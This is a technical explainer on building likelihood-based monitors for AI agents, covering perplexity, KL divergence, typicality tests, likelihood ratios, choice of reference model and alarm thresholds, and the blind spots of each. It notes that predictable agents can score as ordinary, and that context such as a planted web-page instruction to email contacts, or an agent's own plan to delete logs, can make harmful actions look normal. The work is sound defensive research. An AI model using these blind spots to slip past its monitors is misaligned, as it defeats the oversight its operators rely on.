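# Using a pretrained model's likelihood to detect anomalous outputs from AI agents

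## What a reference model's likelihood measures

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so one model can be used to check another's output. The monitored model is often an agent, a language model that works through a task in steps by writing text, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line, and reading the results. A second model, pretrained on a large body of text, computes the probability of the agent's output, and a detector can raise an alarm when that probability is very low. This second model is called the reference model, and its probabilities define what counts as ordinary. An alarm's usefulness depends on what those probabilities measure.

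### Base models, policies and agents

Language models read and write text as tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Pretraining adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large collection of text. The result is called a base model. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

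A base model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers fine-tune it, meaning they train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model keeps learning to predict the next token, but from examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a reward function gives each one a numerical score, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used both stages to make its InstructGPT models. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then trained a reward model on human rankings of outputs, and then ran RL on another 31,000 prompts.

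In RL terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each next token or action. In an agent's run, tokens generated by the policy alternate with tokens from other sources. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) represents this as a sequence of actions and observations, a1 o1 a2 o2 and so on, in which the policy chooses only the actions. For example, the search agent's runs in *KARL* (2026) contain both the queries it generated and the documents it retrieved. A detector should sum the score over the queries alone and use the documents as context, because otherwise the score partly measures how unusual the documents are.

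### Log-loss and perplexity

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. For a prompt x and a response y1 … yT, a reference model Q gives

Q(y | x) = Q(y1 | x) × Q(y2 | x, y1) × … × Q(yT | x, y1 … yT−1).

Taking logarithms turns products of thousands of small numbers into sums, which are easier to handle. The log-loss of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats for the natural logarithm and in bits for base 2. A token with probability 1 has a log-loss of zero, and the log-loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean log-loss per token in nats.

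Suppose a reference model gives the three tokens of a short output the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. Their log-losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 4.61 nats. The mean is 2.23 nats, and the perplexity is e to the power 2.23, or about 9.3. On average, each token was as improbable as one pick from 9.3 equally likely options. The third token accounts for more than two thirds of the total log-loss.

In a longer output, that third token would barely change the mean log-loss. If 999 tokens each have probability 0.9 and one has probability 0.01, the mean is 0.110 nats, against 0.105 without the odd token. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) demonstrates the effect on a copying task, using a small model trained only to copy strings of bits and Google's Gemma 3 4B. It compares a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings get longer, their log-perplexities converge,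 even though copying one as the other is an error. This matters in practice because agents' outputs run to thousands of tokens, and two file names can differ by a single token.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Perplexity concerns the tokens that occurred. Entropy concerns the distribution they came from, a distinction that *Token Buncher* (2025) draws in the same way. The entropy of a distribution P, written H(P), is the log-loss that P expects on its own samples. A fair choice between two options has an entropy of 0.69 nats; a choice at odds of 999 to 1 has an entropy of about 0.008. A log-loss of 4 nats is therefore unremarkable where the reference model's entropy is also 4, as it might be in the middle of a list of surnames, and very remarkable where the entropy is close to zero. (Nearly all of a model's samples have a log-loss close to its entropy; they make up its typical set.)

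Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions. KL(P||Q) is the mean of log P minus log Q over samples from P. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

Suppose an agent, P, can either read a file or delete it, and deletes it half the time. The reference model, Q, assigns deletion a probability of 0.001.

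KL(P||Q) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999) ≈ 2.76 nats

KL(Q||P) = 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.5) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.5) ≈ 0.69 nats

If the reference probability of deletion falls to one in a million, KL(P||Q) rises to 6.21 nats, while KL(Q||P) stays at 0.69. KL(Q||P) is an average over samples from Q, which almost never include a deletion, so deletions contribute almost nothing to it. Cohen and colleagues favour KL(policy||base) for safety because it becomes large whenever the policy fairly often does something that the base model almost rules out. They also interpret it in terms of evidence. If the policy is producing the actions, KL(policy||base) is the amount of evidence for this that an observer expects to collect. At 2.76 nats per decision, three independent decisions yield about 8.3 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of roughly 4,000 to 1.

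Papers often call KL(policy||reference) the reverse KL and KL(reference||policy) the forward KL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) treats supervised fine-tuning as minimising a forward KL, which leads the model to spread probability over everything in the target distribution. It treats RL as minimising a reverse KL, which can lead the model to concentrate on one part of that distribution.

Real text has too many possible outputs to average over, so practitioners estimate KL from samples. The obvious estimate is the log-ratio log P − log Q for each token the policy wrote. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that this estimate is right on average but can be negative for single tokens. In the file example, a deletion gives +6.21 and a read gives −0.69. A common alternative, Q/P − log(Q/P) − 1, has the same mean but is never negative, and it gives 5.22 and 0.31 for the same two actions. Neither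 estimate for a single token is itself a divergence, so labeling it "KL" on a dashboard can mislead readers.

Entropy and KL divergence together account for the score a detector computes. Since −log Q equals −log P plus (log P − log Q), averaging both sides over the agent's own outputs gives

expected log-loss of P's outputs under Q = H(P) + KL(P||Q).

In the file example, the agent's entropy is 0.69 nats and the divergence is 2.76, so the reference model's expected log-loss is 3.45. The detector measures only the sum, not how much each part contributed. An agent with varied output will therefore score high even with no divergence. A more troublesome case is an agent that diverges but scores low. Suppose the reference model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent always takes the likelier one. The agent's KL(P||Q) is 0.105 nats, but its entropy is zero, so its expected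 log-loss is also 0.105. The reference model's own samples average 0.325, so an agent that used to match the reference model would look more ordinary after changing in this way.

### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

The same quantity has a long-standing role in training. When Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on human preferences, they did not maximise the reward r alone. They maximised

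r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ),

where π is the policy, ρ is the model it started from and β is a coefficient. On average the subtracted term is β times KL(π||ρ). With β at 0.1, each deletion in the file example would cost the agent 0.62 units of reward. The penalty had several jobs: to keep the policy's outputs varied, to hold it within the range where the learned reward was valid, and to keep the text coherent and on topic. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces the idea to earlier work by Jaques and colleagues under the names "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control".

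*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) splits the KL-penalized objective into three terms: the reward, −β log π, and +β log π_ref. The second term rewards entropy. The third is −β times the log-loss under the reference model, so the policy gains β units of reward for every nat by which it lowers the score that a likelihood detector would compute. Developers who use the KL penalty therefore train their agents to stay likely under a reference model before anyone installs a detector.

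The strength of this pull depends on β. The optimal policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If one response earns one unit more reward than another, its odds relative to the other are about 2.7 times what they were under the reference model when β is 1, and about 22,000 times when β is 0.1. When β is zero, only the reward matters, as *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out.

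The penalty can use a reference model other than the base model. InstructGPT penalized divergence from the supervised fine-tuned model, and *KARL* allows either the base model or an earlier checkpoint from the same RL training. An agent can stay close to a fine-tuned model or earlier checkpoint and still end up some way from the base model, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality and small steps do not guarantee a small total. The objective has the same form for agents with tools. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) includes the set of tools in the context for both the policy and the reference model.

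It is no longer safe to assume that a language model trained with RL was penalized for moving away from its base policy, as Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 of all cutting-edge models. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source RL system, drops the penalty because a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) drops it for a similar reason and to avoid keeping a copy of the reference model in memory. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty for reasoning and agent tasks, but varies its strength by domain and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites other work in which a well-designed penalty improves both performance and stability. Anyone judging a detector should find out whether the agent's developer used a penalty and how strong it was.

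Even without a penalty, RL may keep a model fairly close to where it began. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, with a reward for success and no KL term. RL reached similar accuracy to supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, with much smaller shifts in KL. They attribute this to RL learning from the model's own samples, which means it can only strengthen responses that already had some probability. This doesn't contradict *DAPO* and *Magistral*, because RL can move a model less than supervised training does and still move it a long way over a long run. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the divergence grows gradually throughout RL. However, *RL's Razor* measures KL(original||tuned), which, as the file example showed, can stay small while the tuned model does things the original almost never would.

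### Rare, different and harmful

A very high log-loss on an agent's tool call supports three separate claims to very different degrees: that the call is rare, that something other than the ordinary process produced it, and that it is dangerous.

Log-loss measures how unlikely an output is under a particular reference model in a particular context. It does not measure quality. For example, a correct 256-bit checksum has a log-loss of about 177 nats on average under any model that cannot compute it, and a software agent may have to print dozens of them in an afternoon.

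An output's score is evidence of a different process only if that process puts its probability where the reference model puts little. RL on reasoning tasks often breaks this assumption. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) sampled responses to two math competition problems from a Qwen base model and its RL-trained version, with 16 responses per problem from each model. The base model's perplexity on the RL-trained model's responses was in the lower part of its range on its own responses. Two problems are limited evidence, but *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports the same trend on several benchmarks over the course of training. This is consistent with the growing divergence in *Olmo 3*. RL tends to reduce entropy, and if H(P) falls by more than KL(P||Q) rises, the log-loss falls even as the trained model diverges from the reference model.

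Researchers disagree about how much of the change from RL consists of favouring outputs that were already likely. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched RL on some reasoning tasks by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model, one that exaggerates its existing preferences. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried this on harder competition problems and found no consistent gain. They then generated responses with the base model, substituting the RL-trained model's top token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RL-trained model, and responses nearly doubled in length. A few tokens can therefore change the course of an entire response. Those tokens may still be fairly likely under the base model, whose second choice can have a probability of 0.3. Even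 if each substitution added 3 nats of log-loss, the mean over the response would rise by only 0.12 nats per token.

A detector with access to both the agent's and the reference model's probabilities can do better by computing the likelihood ratio, the probability of an output under the agent divided by its probability under the reference model. But if the agent was trained with a KL penalty, a high ratio can be an ordinary result of training. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) proves that for the optimal policy, the log of this ratio multiplied by the penalty's weight, β, equals the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average from the same point, as judged by the training objective. The ratio is therefore highest for the actions that the reward most favored, and if the reward was sound, these are actions the agent was meant to learn.

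Likelihood measures harm even less directly. The InstructGPT team at first asked its labellers to mark potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The same toxic sentence does damage in a customer chatbot but is useful as training data for a toxicity filter. The command that deletes a directory is short, standard and common in the documentation that base models train on. After a few lines about clearing disk space, it will have a low log-loss whether the directory holds temporary files or the only copy of a company's records. Rare output may well be harmful more often than ordinary output in a given deployment, but the builder of a detector has to measure that correlation on the deployment's own data.

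## Choosing the score, the reference model and the alarm threshold

The designer of a detector has to choose how to turn the reference model's probabilities into a score, which model to use as the reference, and how extreme a score must be to raise an alarm. The simplest design raises an alarm when an output's likelihood is low. This catches random strings easily but misses anomalies that are more predictable than normal output, and trained agents can produce many of these.

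### Why the likeliest output is untypical

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a log-loss of 15.2 bits. Any particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails has a log-loss of 46.9 bits, so it is about 3.5 billion times less probable. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they come up in 13% of sets of 100 tosses, while 100 heads comes up in one set in 38,000. About 97% of sets contain between 4 and 16 tails and have a log-loss between 28 and 66 bits. By the plain rule, 100 heads is the most ordinary result possible, even though anyone who saw it should suspect a different coin.

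Text has the same property. If an agent gets stuck and prints one line over and over, a reference model soon predicts each new copy with near certainty, and the mean log-loss falls towards zero.

Anomalous text can also score as ordinary without any repetition, when the agent's low entropy outweighs its KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model's entropy is 2.0 nats per token, which is also the average score of its own samples. An agent's average score is the sum of its entropy and its divergence, so an agent with an entropy of 0.5 and a divergence of 1.0 scores 1.5. Over 1,000 tokens, an observer with both models' probabilities would expect 1,000 nats of evidence that the text did not come from the reference model, but the plain rule would still rank the text as more ordinary than the reference model's own samples.

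Training pushes real models in this direction. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained with RL on human feedback put nearly all of their next-token probability on a single token, more so than base models do. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) drew 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models before and after RL. The entropy of the final answers fell at every level of difficulty. On questions that the base model almost never got right, the trained model often settled on a wrong answer. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, the base model's solutions, whether correct or not, became less and less likely under the trained model.

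The size of this effect depends on the training recipe. *SAGE* (2026) compared standard RL with variants that encourage exploration, sampling 64 responses per model to each of two competition geometry problems. The exploratory variants produced more responses with high perplexity under the base model. Two problems are weak evidence, but the result suggests that the plain rule might work on one developer's agent and fail on another's.

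Machine-written text tends to score as more ordinary than human text. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three AI systems rewrite personal narratives, then scored the originals and rewrites with GPT-2. The originals had a mean perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, reports a mean log-likelihood of −2.24 for human text and −1.83 for machine text, with standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.34. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the best single threshold would misclassify about 28% of the human texts and 32% of the machine texts.

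### What carries over from image models

Experiments on image models showed how badly the plain rule can fail. For *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the image model Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The photographs scored 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference favoured the unfamiliar images by about 3,300 bits each. The effect also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text. A model trained on house numbers gave no such advantage to photographs.

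The coin example is one possible explanation. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) gives a continuous version of it, using a bell-shaped distribution in 784 dimensions. Likelihood is highest at the centre, but samples almost never occur there, because nearly all of them lie in a thin shell about 28 units away. The argument applies directly to text, since tokens are discrete, like coin tosses.

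A second argument carries over only in part. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the plain rule can misrank anomalies even when the model is exactly right. For continuous data, a model gives a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, and re-encoding the data changes the densities by stretching some regions and squeezing others. They prove that a suitable re-encoding can give every point almost any chosen density without losing information. Whether a point is anomalous should not depend on how the data is encoded, so they conclude that density alone can't define an anomaly.

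A string of tokens has a true probability that stays the same when the tokens are renamed, so text does not have this exact problem. But Le Lan and Dinh point to a related one, which is that somebody has to decide which inputs count as the same, through tokenization, encoding or even the choice of language. Suppose a reference model gives a harmless action a probability of 0.5, spread evenly over 100 ways of writing it. Each version has a log-loss of 5.3 nats. A harmful action with a probability of 0.05 and only one way to write it has a log-loss of 3.0 nats, so it looks more ordinary even though it is a tenth as likely. Averaging log-loss per token also makes the score depend on how the tokenizer splits the string. A string with a total log-loss of 12 nats scores 3 as four tokens and 2 as six.

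*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that backward rankings are rare in ordinary tables of data. They do occur in text, where differences in length can cause them. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) treated newsgroup posts as normal and short sentences from film reviews as anomalies. The plain likelihood from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave an AUROC of 0.008, which means that the detector ranked almost every pair of one normal and one anomalous text the wrong way round. The newsgroup posts were much longer, and every extra token adds to the total log-loss.

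Dividing by the number of tokens removes most, but not all, of this effect, because the first tokens of a text have little context and are harder to predict. Differences in length can also make a detector look better than it is. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested an anomaly score built from a language model's features instead of its likelihood. Its AUROC on spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 once the normal and anomalous texts had matching lengths. On hate speech of matched length, a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644, while a distance score computed from the same features without labels reached 0.444, worse than guessing. The anomalies formed a tighter cluster than the normal texts, much as the predictable agent's outputs do in log-loss.

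### Testing both tails

If an unusually low log-loss is suspicious too, an obvious repair is to raise an alarm in both directions. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a test that does so. It takes a batch of M outputs x1 … xM and raises an alarm when

| (1/M) × (−log Q(x1) − … − log Q(xM)) − H | > ε,

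where H is the model's entropy and ε the tolerance. They first estimated H from the model's own samples, but the mean log-loss on the training data worked markedly better. For ε they used held-out normal data. They drew many random batches of size M from it, computed the left-hand side for each, and took the 99th percentile.

For the Glow model trained on photographs, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images but every batch of ten, with false alarms at about 1%. The test failed when the two sets of images had the same distribution of log-loss. For example, under a PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing, pictures of letters had almost exactly the same scores as clothing, and the test flagged 1% of the letter batches regardless of their size. In general, a two-sided test misses any anomaly whose typical outputs all lie within the reference model's typical set. This set is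 larger when the reference model has higher entropy, so the test can miss more anomalies.

A monitor often has to judge one output at a time. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) tested single images in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. The table gives AUROCs for models that predict an image pixel by pixel. The last column uses a likelihood ratio, which compares the model's probability with the probability implied by a general-purpose image compressor.

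| Normal images | Anomalies | Low likelihood only | Both tails | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | faces | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | house numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Faces | house numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | house numbers | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

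With these models, the two-sided test never did worse than guessing. It lost some accuracy when the anomalies were less likely than normal data, as in the top row, because it also raises alarms for unusually high likelihoods, where there were few anomalies. Choi and colleagues reported strong results with another score, the average log-likelihood over several separately trained models minus its variance, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce them.

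Wang and colleagues also construct an anomaly that a typicality test cannot catch, a repeating pattern whose average size exactly matches that of typical data. In text, a passage in which 90% of the tokens have a log-loss of 1 nat and 10% have a log-loss of 11 nats has a mean of 2.0, the same as the typical output of the reference model in the earlier example. A monitor should therefore check the distribution of log-loss within an output as well as the mean.

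Agents raise a further difficulty, because a single value of H is a poor description of a transcript that mixes prose, code and file listings. The theory of typical sets covers independent draws and processes whose statistics stay stable over time, and such a transcript is neither. The remedy is to use the reference model's entropy at each position. At position t, the model's full next-token distribution gives an expected log-loss Ht and a variance Vt. If ℓt is the log-loss of the token that actually occurred, the score is

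z = [(ℓ1 − H1) + … + (ℓT − HT)] / √(V1 + … + VT).

For text sampled from the reference model, z has a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of about one, whatever the mix of material. The 4-nat surname from the previous section adds almost nothing to the numerator, but a 4-nat token adds almost 4 nats when the model had put nearly all its probability on a different token.

"Oddballness", a baseline in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025), is another way to handle this problem. It scores each token by adding up how much more probable each likelier alternative was. If the token and every alternative have a probability of 0.01, the score is zero. If the token has 0.01 and one alternative has 0.99, the score is 0.98. The paper takes the maximum score over a text, so that averaging over many tokens doesn't hide a single odd one.

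### Comparing two models

If the distribution of normal outputs, Q, and the distribution of anomalies, A, are both known, the best score for an output y is the ratio A(y)/Q(y). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the outputs whose ratio is above some threshold gives the highest detection rate of any test with the same false-alarm rate. Flagging y adds Q(y) to the false-alarm rate and A(y) to the detection rate, so the best outputs to flag are those that add the most detection per unit of false alarm.

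The anomaly distribution A is unknown, and the plain rule of flagging low likelihood implicitly guesses at it. The rule is optimal if A is the same for every string, because A/Q is then largest where Q is smallest. That assumption is reasonable for random characters but poor for an agent with a purpose. Some assumption about A is still unavoidable, because no test beats chance against a completely unspecified anomaly distribution, according to a proof cited by Le Lan and Dinh.

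Zhang and colleagues use a base model as the guess and fine-tune a copy of it on normal data. The copy is the reference model, since it defines what is ordinary, and the base model represents everything else that people write. They score each text by dividing its probability under the base model by its probability under the copy. On the newsgroup and film-review pair, this ratio had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.008 for plain likelihood. On harder tests, in which the anomalies were requests to a voice assistant outside its known categories, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.917 on one dataset and from 0.912 to 0.993 on another.

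Plain likelihood beat the likelihood ratio on two of three spam datasets. For text messages, it scored 0.960 and the ratio scored 0.866. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and a base model is a poor model of misspelled text because it also assigns misspellings low probability. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the numerator model on examples of spam, the ratio reached 1.000. Even a modest number of real examples of the target behaviour may help more than a better formula.

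More recent work on detecting machine-written text shows a drawback of ratios. Detectors of such text flag *low* perplexity, and *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that they wrongly flag formal human writing, which is also predictable. Normalising the score by what the model expects, much as z does, removed the problem. As the normalisation increased, the AUROC for telling formal from informal human writing fell from 0.78 to 0.51, close to the ideal of 0.5. The pattern held for three sizes of GPT-2. But the corrected score was worse at recognising text from other generators, because the original score had relied partly on the same crude signal that caused the false alarms.

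For an agent, the most direct score is the likelihood ratio between the agent and the reference model. The log of this ratio, averaged over the agent's outputs, is the KL divergence, so the agent's entropy no longer confounds the score. The table shows the tests applied to four imaginary agents, using a reference model with an entropy of 2.0. All values are in nats per token.

| Agent | Entropy | KL divergence | Mean log-loss | Plain rule | Both tails | Mean log-ratio |
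|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | no alarm | no alarm | 0 |
| Erratic | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | alarm | alarm | 0.5 |
| Predictable, diverging | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | no alarm | alarm | 1.0 |
| Predictable, diverging further | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | no alarm | no alarm | 1.5 |

The ratio requires the agent's own token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often withhold, as *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) notes. It also responds to every effect of training, including the intended ones. Ideally, the denominator would be the probability that the agent produces the output when behaving well, and the numerator would be the probability that the same agent produces it when behaving badly. A model fine-tuned on checked transcripts can approximate the denominator. The numerator is harder to approximate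 because examples of serious misbehaviour are scarce and the next case may not resemble them.

### How much any test can detect

A likelihood ratio is the best test, but the best test may still be weak. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits what is possible:

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ ½ × exp(−KL).

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses this inequality to calculate how much data is needed to detect a small preference between two models. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) traces it to work by Bretagnolle and Huber in 1978 and improves the factor from ½ to about 0.69. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies with 1% false alarms has error rates that sum to 0.11, so the total divergence over everything it scores must be at least ln(0.69/0.11), or 1.8 nats. An agent that diverges by 0.001 nats per token must therefore write at least 1,800 tokens before any detector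 could reach those rates.

The inequality holds for KL in either order, so the smaller of the two values sets the tighter limit. In the previous section's file example, KL(agent||reference) was 2.76 nats, which gives a limit of 0.03 with the factor of ½, but KL(reference||agent) was 0.69 nats, which gives 0.25. The best test on a single decision flags deletions, with a miss rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which sum to 0.501. The larger limit is closer to this sum, so it gives a better idea of the difficulty.

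Suppose an agent matches the reference model in 99 runs out of 100 and in the other does something the reference model never does. KL(agent||reference) is then infinite, but a test that sees only one randomly chosen run can't have false-alarm and miss rates that sum to less than 0.99, because that run is most likely to be one of the 99. The bad run itself would be easy to recognise. Sampling a few of an agent's runs to certify it as safe is therefore much less reliable against rare misbehaviour than scoring every run.

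### Which model to use as the reference

The agent's base model is the usual first choice for the reference model. It normally shares the agent's tokenizer, so the two models' probabilities can be compared token by token, and it predates the fine-tuning, so it cannot have acquired unwanted behavior from it. But the comparison counts every effect of fine-tuning as a deviation, including the agent's polite tone and its format for tool calls. A later section, "Measuring how fine-tuning has changed a model", uses this comparison to study the training itself.

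An instruction-tuned model already assigns high probability to the agent's tone and format, but its low entropy is a drawback. If it puts 0.99 on one way of starting a sentence and divides the remaining 0.01 among all the others, a harmless rewording can lower the log-likelihood by 7 nats or more. It may also have learned the behaviour that the detector is meant to find, particularly if its training was similar to the agent's.

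A model fine-tuned on the deployment's own benign records best approximates the denominator of the Neyman–Pearson likelihood ratio. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) describes a detector whose reference model was fine-tuned on simulated activity logs of benign employees, written as text with one document per user per day. The detector's score is the mean log-loss, but some of the scored tokens describe the calendar, the organisation or the user's simulated personality rather than the user's actions. To score only behaviour, a builder can supply these fields as context and leave them out of the average.

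A reference model from another family is independent of the agent's training, which helps if the concern is a fault that the agent shares with other models in its family. But it may be less able to detect the effects of training. *RLCD* (2023) used the base version of GPT-3 to score the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model before and after several kinds of preference training. On prompts designed to test harmlessness, the perplexity was 2.41 before this training and between 2.23 and 2.33 after it, even though the training had changed the model's behavior. A reference from another family can also be much more sensitive to some agents than to others. *Voice Under Revision* used GPT-2 to score original texts and their rewrites, and the gap between the two was 1.18 standard deviations for GPT-5.4 but only 0.19 for Gemini. A threshold that works for one agent may therefore be useless for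 another. If the tokenizers differ, the builder should divide the total log-loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens.

A reference model that is much weaker than the agent can cause false alarms on competent work. It might give a low probability to the correct next step of a proof, or to a function name that a stronger model would infer from the rest of the code. Upgrading the reference model reduces these false alarms. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier researchers who computed the same ratio with GPT-2 found it inferior to another method, whereas with 7-billion-parameter models it performed better. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters made little further difference.

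The option that needs the least compute is a table of n-gram counts, which estimates the next token's probability from how often short sequences of tokens occurred in a large corpus. It is fast, and anyone can look up the counts behind a score. But it uses only the last few tokens as context, so a long file name gets as low a likelihood the tenth time it appears as the first, and an action that makes no sense for the task can get a high likelihood if its wording is common. It is therefore better at detecting garbled strings than bad decisions. The next section, "Screening text for adversarial suffixes", covers how n-gram filters performed against attacks.

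### Whether to include the task prompt

The reference model can score an output with or without the prompt as context, and this choice can greatly change the results. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in a test where specialised models answered questions from inside and outside their fields. When a mathematics model was tested with general-knowledge questions as anomalies, including the question raised the AUROC from 0.638 to 0.739. When a legal model was tested with questions about everyday physical tasks, including the question lowered the AUROC from 0.992 to 0.0045. Scoring the answer alone was the only one of their four variants whose AUROC stayed above 0.5 throughout.

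Including context when scoring an agent's actions can prevent false alarms. A request to rename 40 files makes 40 rename commands unsurprising, and without it they would look like a burst of strange activity. But context can also make bad actions look normal. Suppose a web page contains a planted instruction to email the user's contacts to a stranger. With the page in its context, a reference model may assign the resulting email a fairly high likelihood. Similarly, if the agent's written reasoning includes a plan to delete the logs, the deletion that follows is unsurprising.

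A monitor can score each action twice, once given only the user's request and once given the whole transcript. If an email's negative log-likelihood is 60 nats given only the request and 10 given the transcript, something the agent read or wrote along the way accounts for the 50-nat difference. Legitimate actions also produce such gaps, for instance when an agent copies an address from a document as the user asked, so the gap is better for showing reviewers where to look than for triggering an alarm.

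### Spelling can outweigh meaning

No choice of context or reference model makes log-loss a measure of meaning. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, give a small demonstration with GPT-2:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

In one example, reversing a text's meaning raised its mean log-loss by 0.55 nats per token, while one stray letter raised it by 2.03. This example has been used to argue against relying on perplexity to judge whether a reader would notice tampering.

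In their measurements of real attacks on text classifiers, attacks that swap whole words also generally left a lower perplexity than attacks that alter single characters. One word-swapping method, TextGrad, produced film reviews with a perplexity of about 335, compared with 569 for their own character-level attack. Yet TextGrad's inventors reported that 56.5% of its changes altered the meaning of the sentence. An agent's most consequential choice can also be a single word, such as "production" instead of "staging" in a command. Both words are common, so a typo in a harmless comment may well score higher.

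### Setting the threshold

The threshold should be based on the scores of benign outputs from the same agent on the same kinds of task. Samples from the reference model can't replace these, because a trained agent's outputs differ from them even when it behaves perfectly. Someone has to check the benign set for misbehaviour, which would raise the threshold and cause the detector to miss similar cases later.

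For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the builder can score 1,000 benign runs and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Because of sampling error, the true rate is then likely to be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Lower rates need far more data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the builder needs about 30,000 benign runs with no false alarms.

These figures assume that future runs resemble the benign set. A new version of the agent or the reference model, or a new group of customers, can break that assumption, and the threshold then needs resetting. Checking the false-alarm rate separately by task type and length also helps, because an overall rate of 1% could be zero for short coding tasks and 15% for long documents in a language that the reference model handles poorly.

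The threshold also depends on whether false alarms are counted per call or per run. If each tool call has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the false alarms are independent, a run of 200 calls has an 87% chance of at least one. Keeping the rate for whole runs at 1% requires a rate of about 0.005% per call. Alternatively, the threshold can be based on the highest score in each benign run, which also allows for false alarms that come in clusters.

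### Base rates

Suppose an agent produces a million outputs, of which 100 are bad, and the detector catches 90% of the bad outputs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 90 bad outputs and 9,999 good ones, so about 0.9% of its alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one in 11,000 good outputs.

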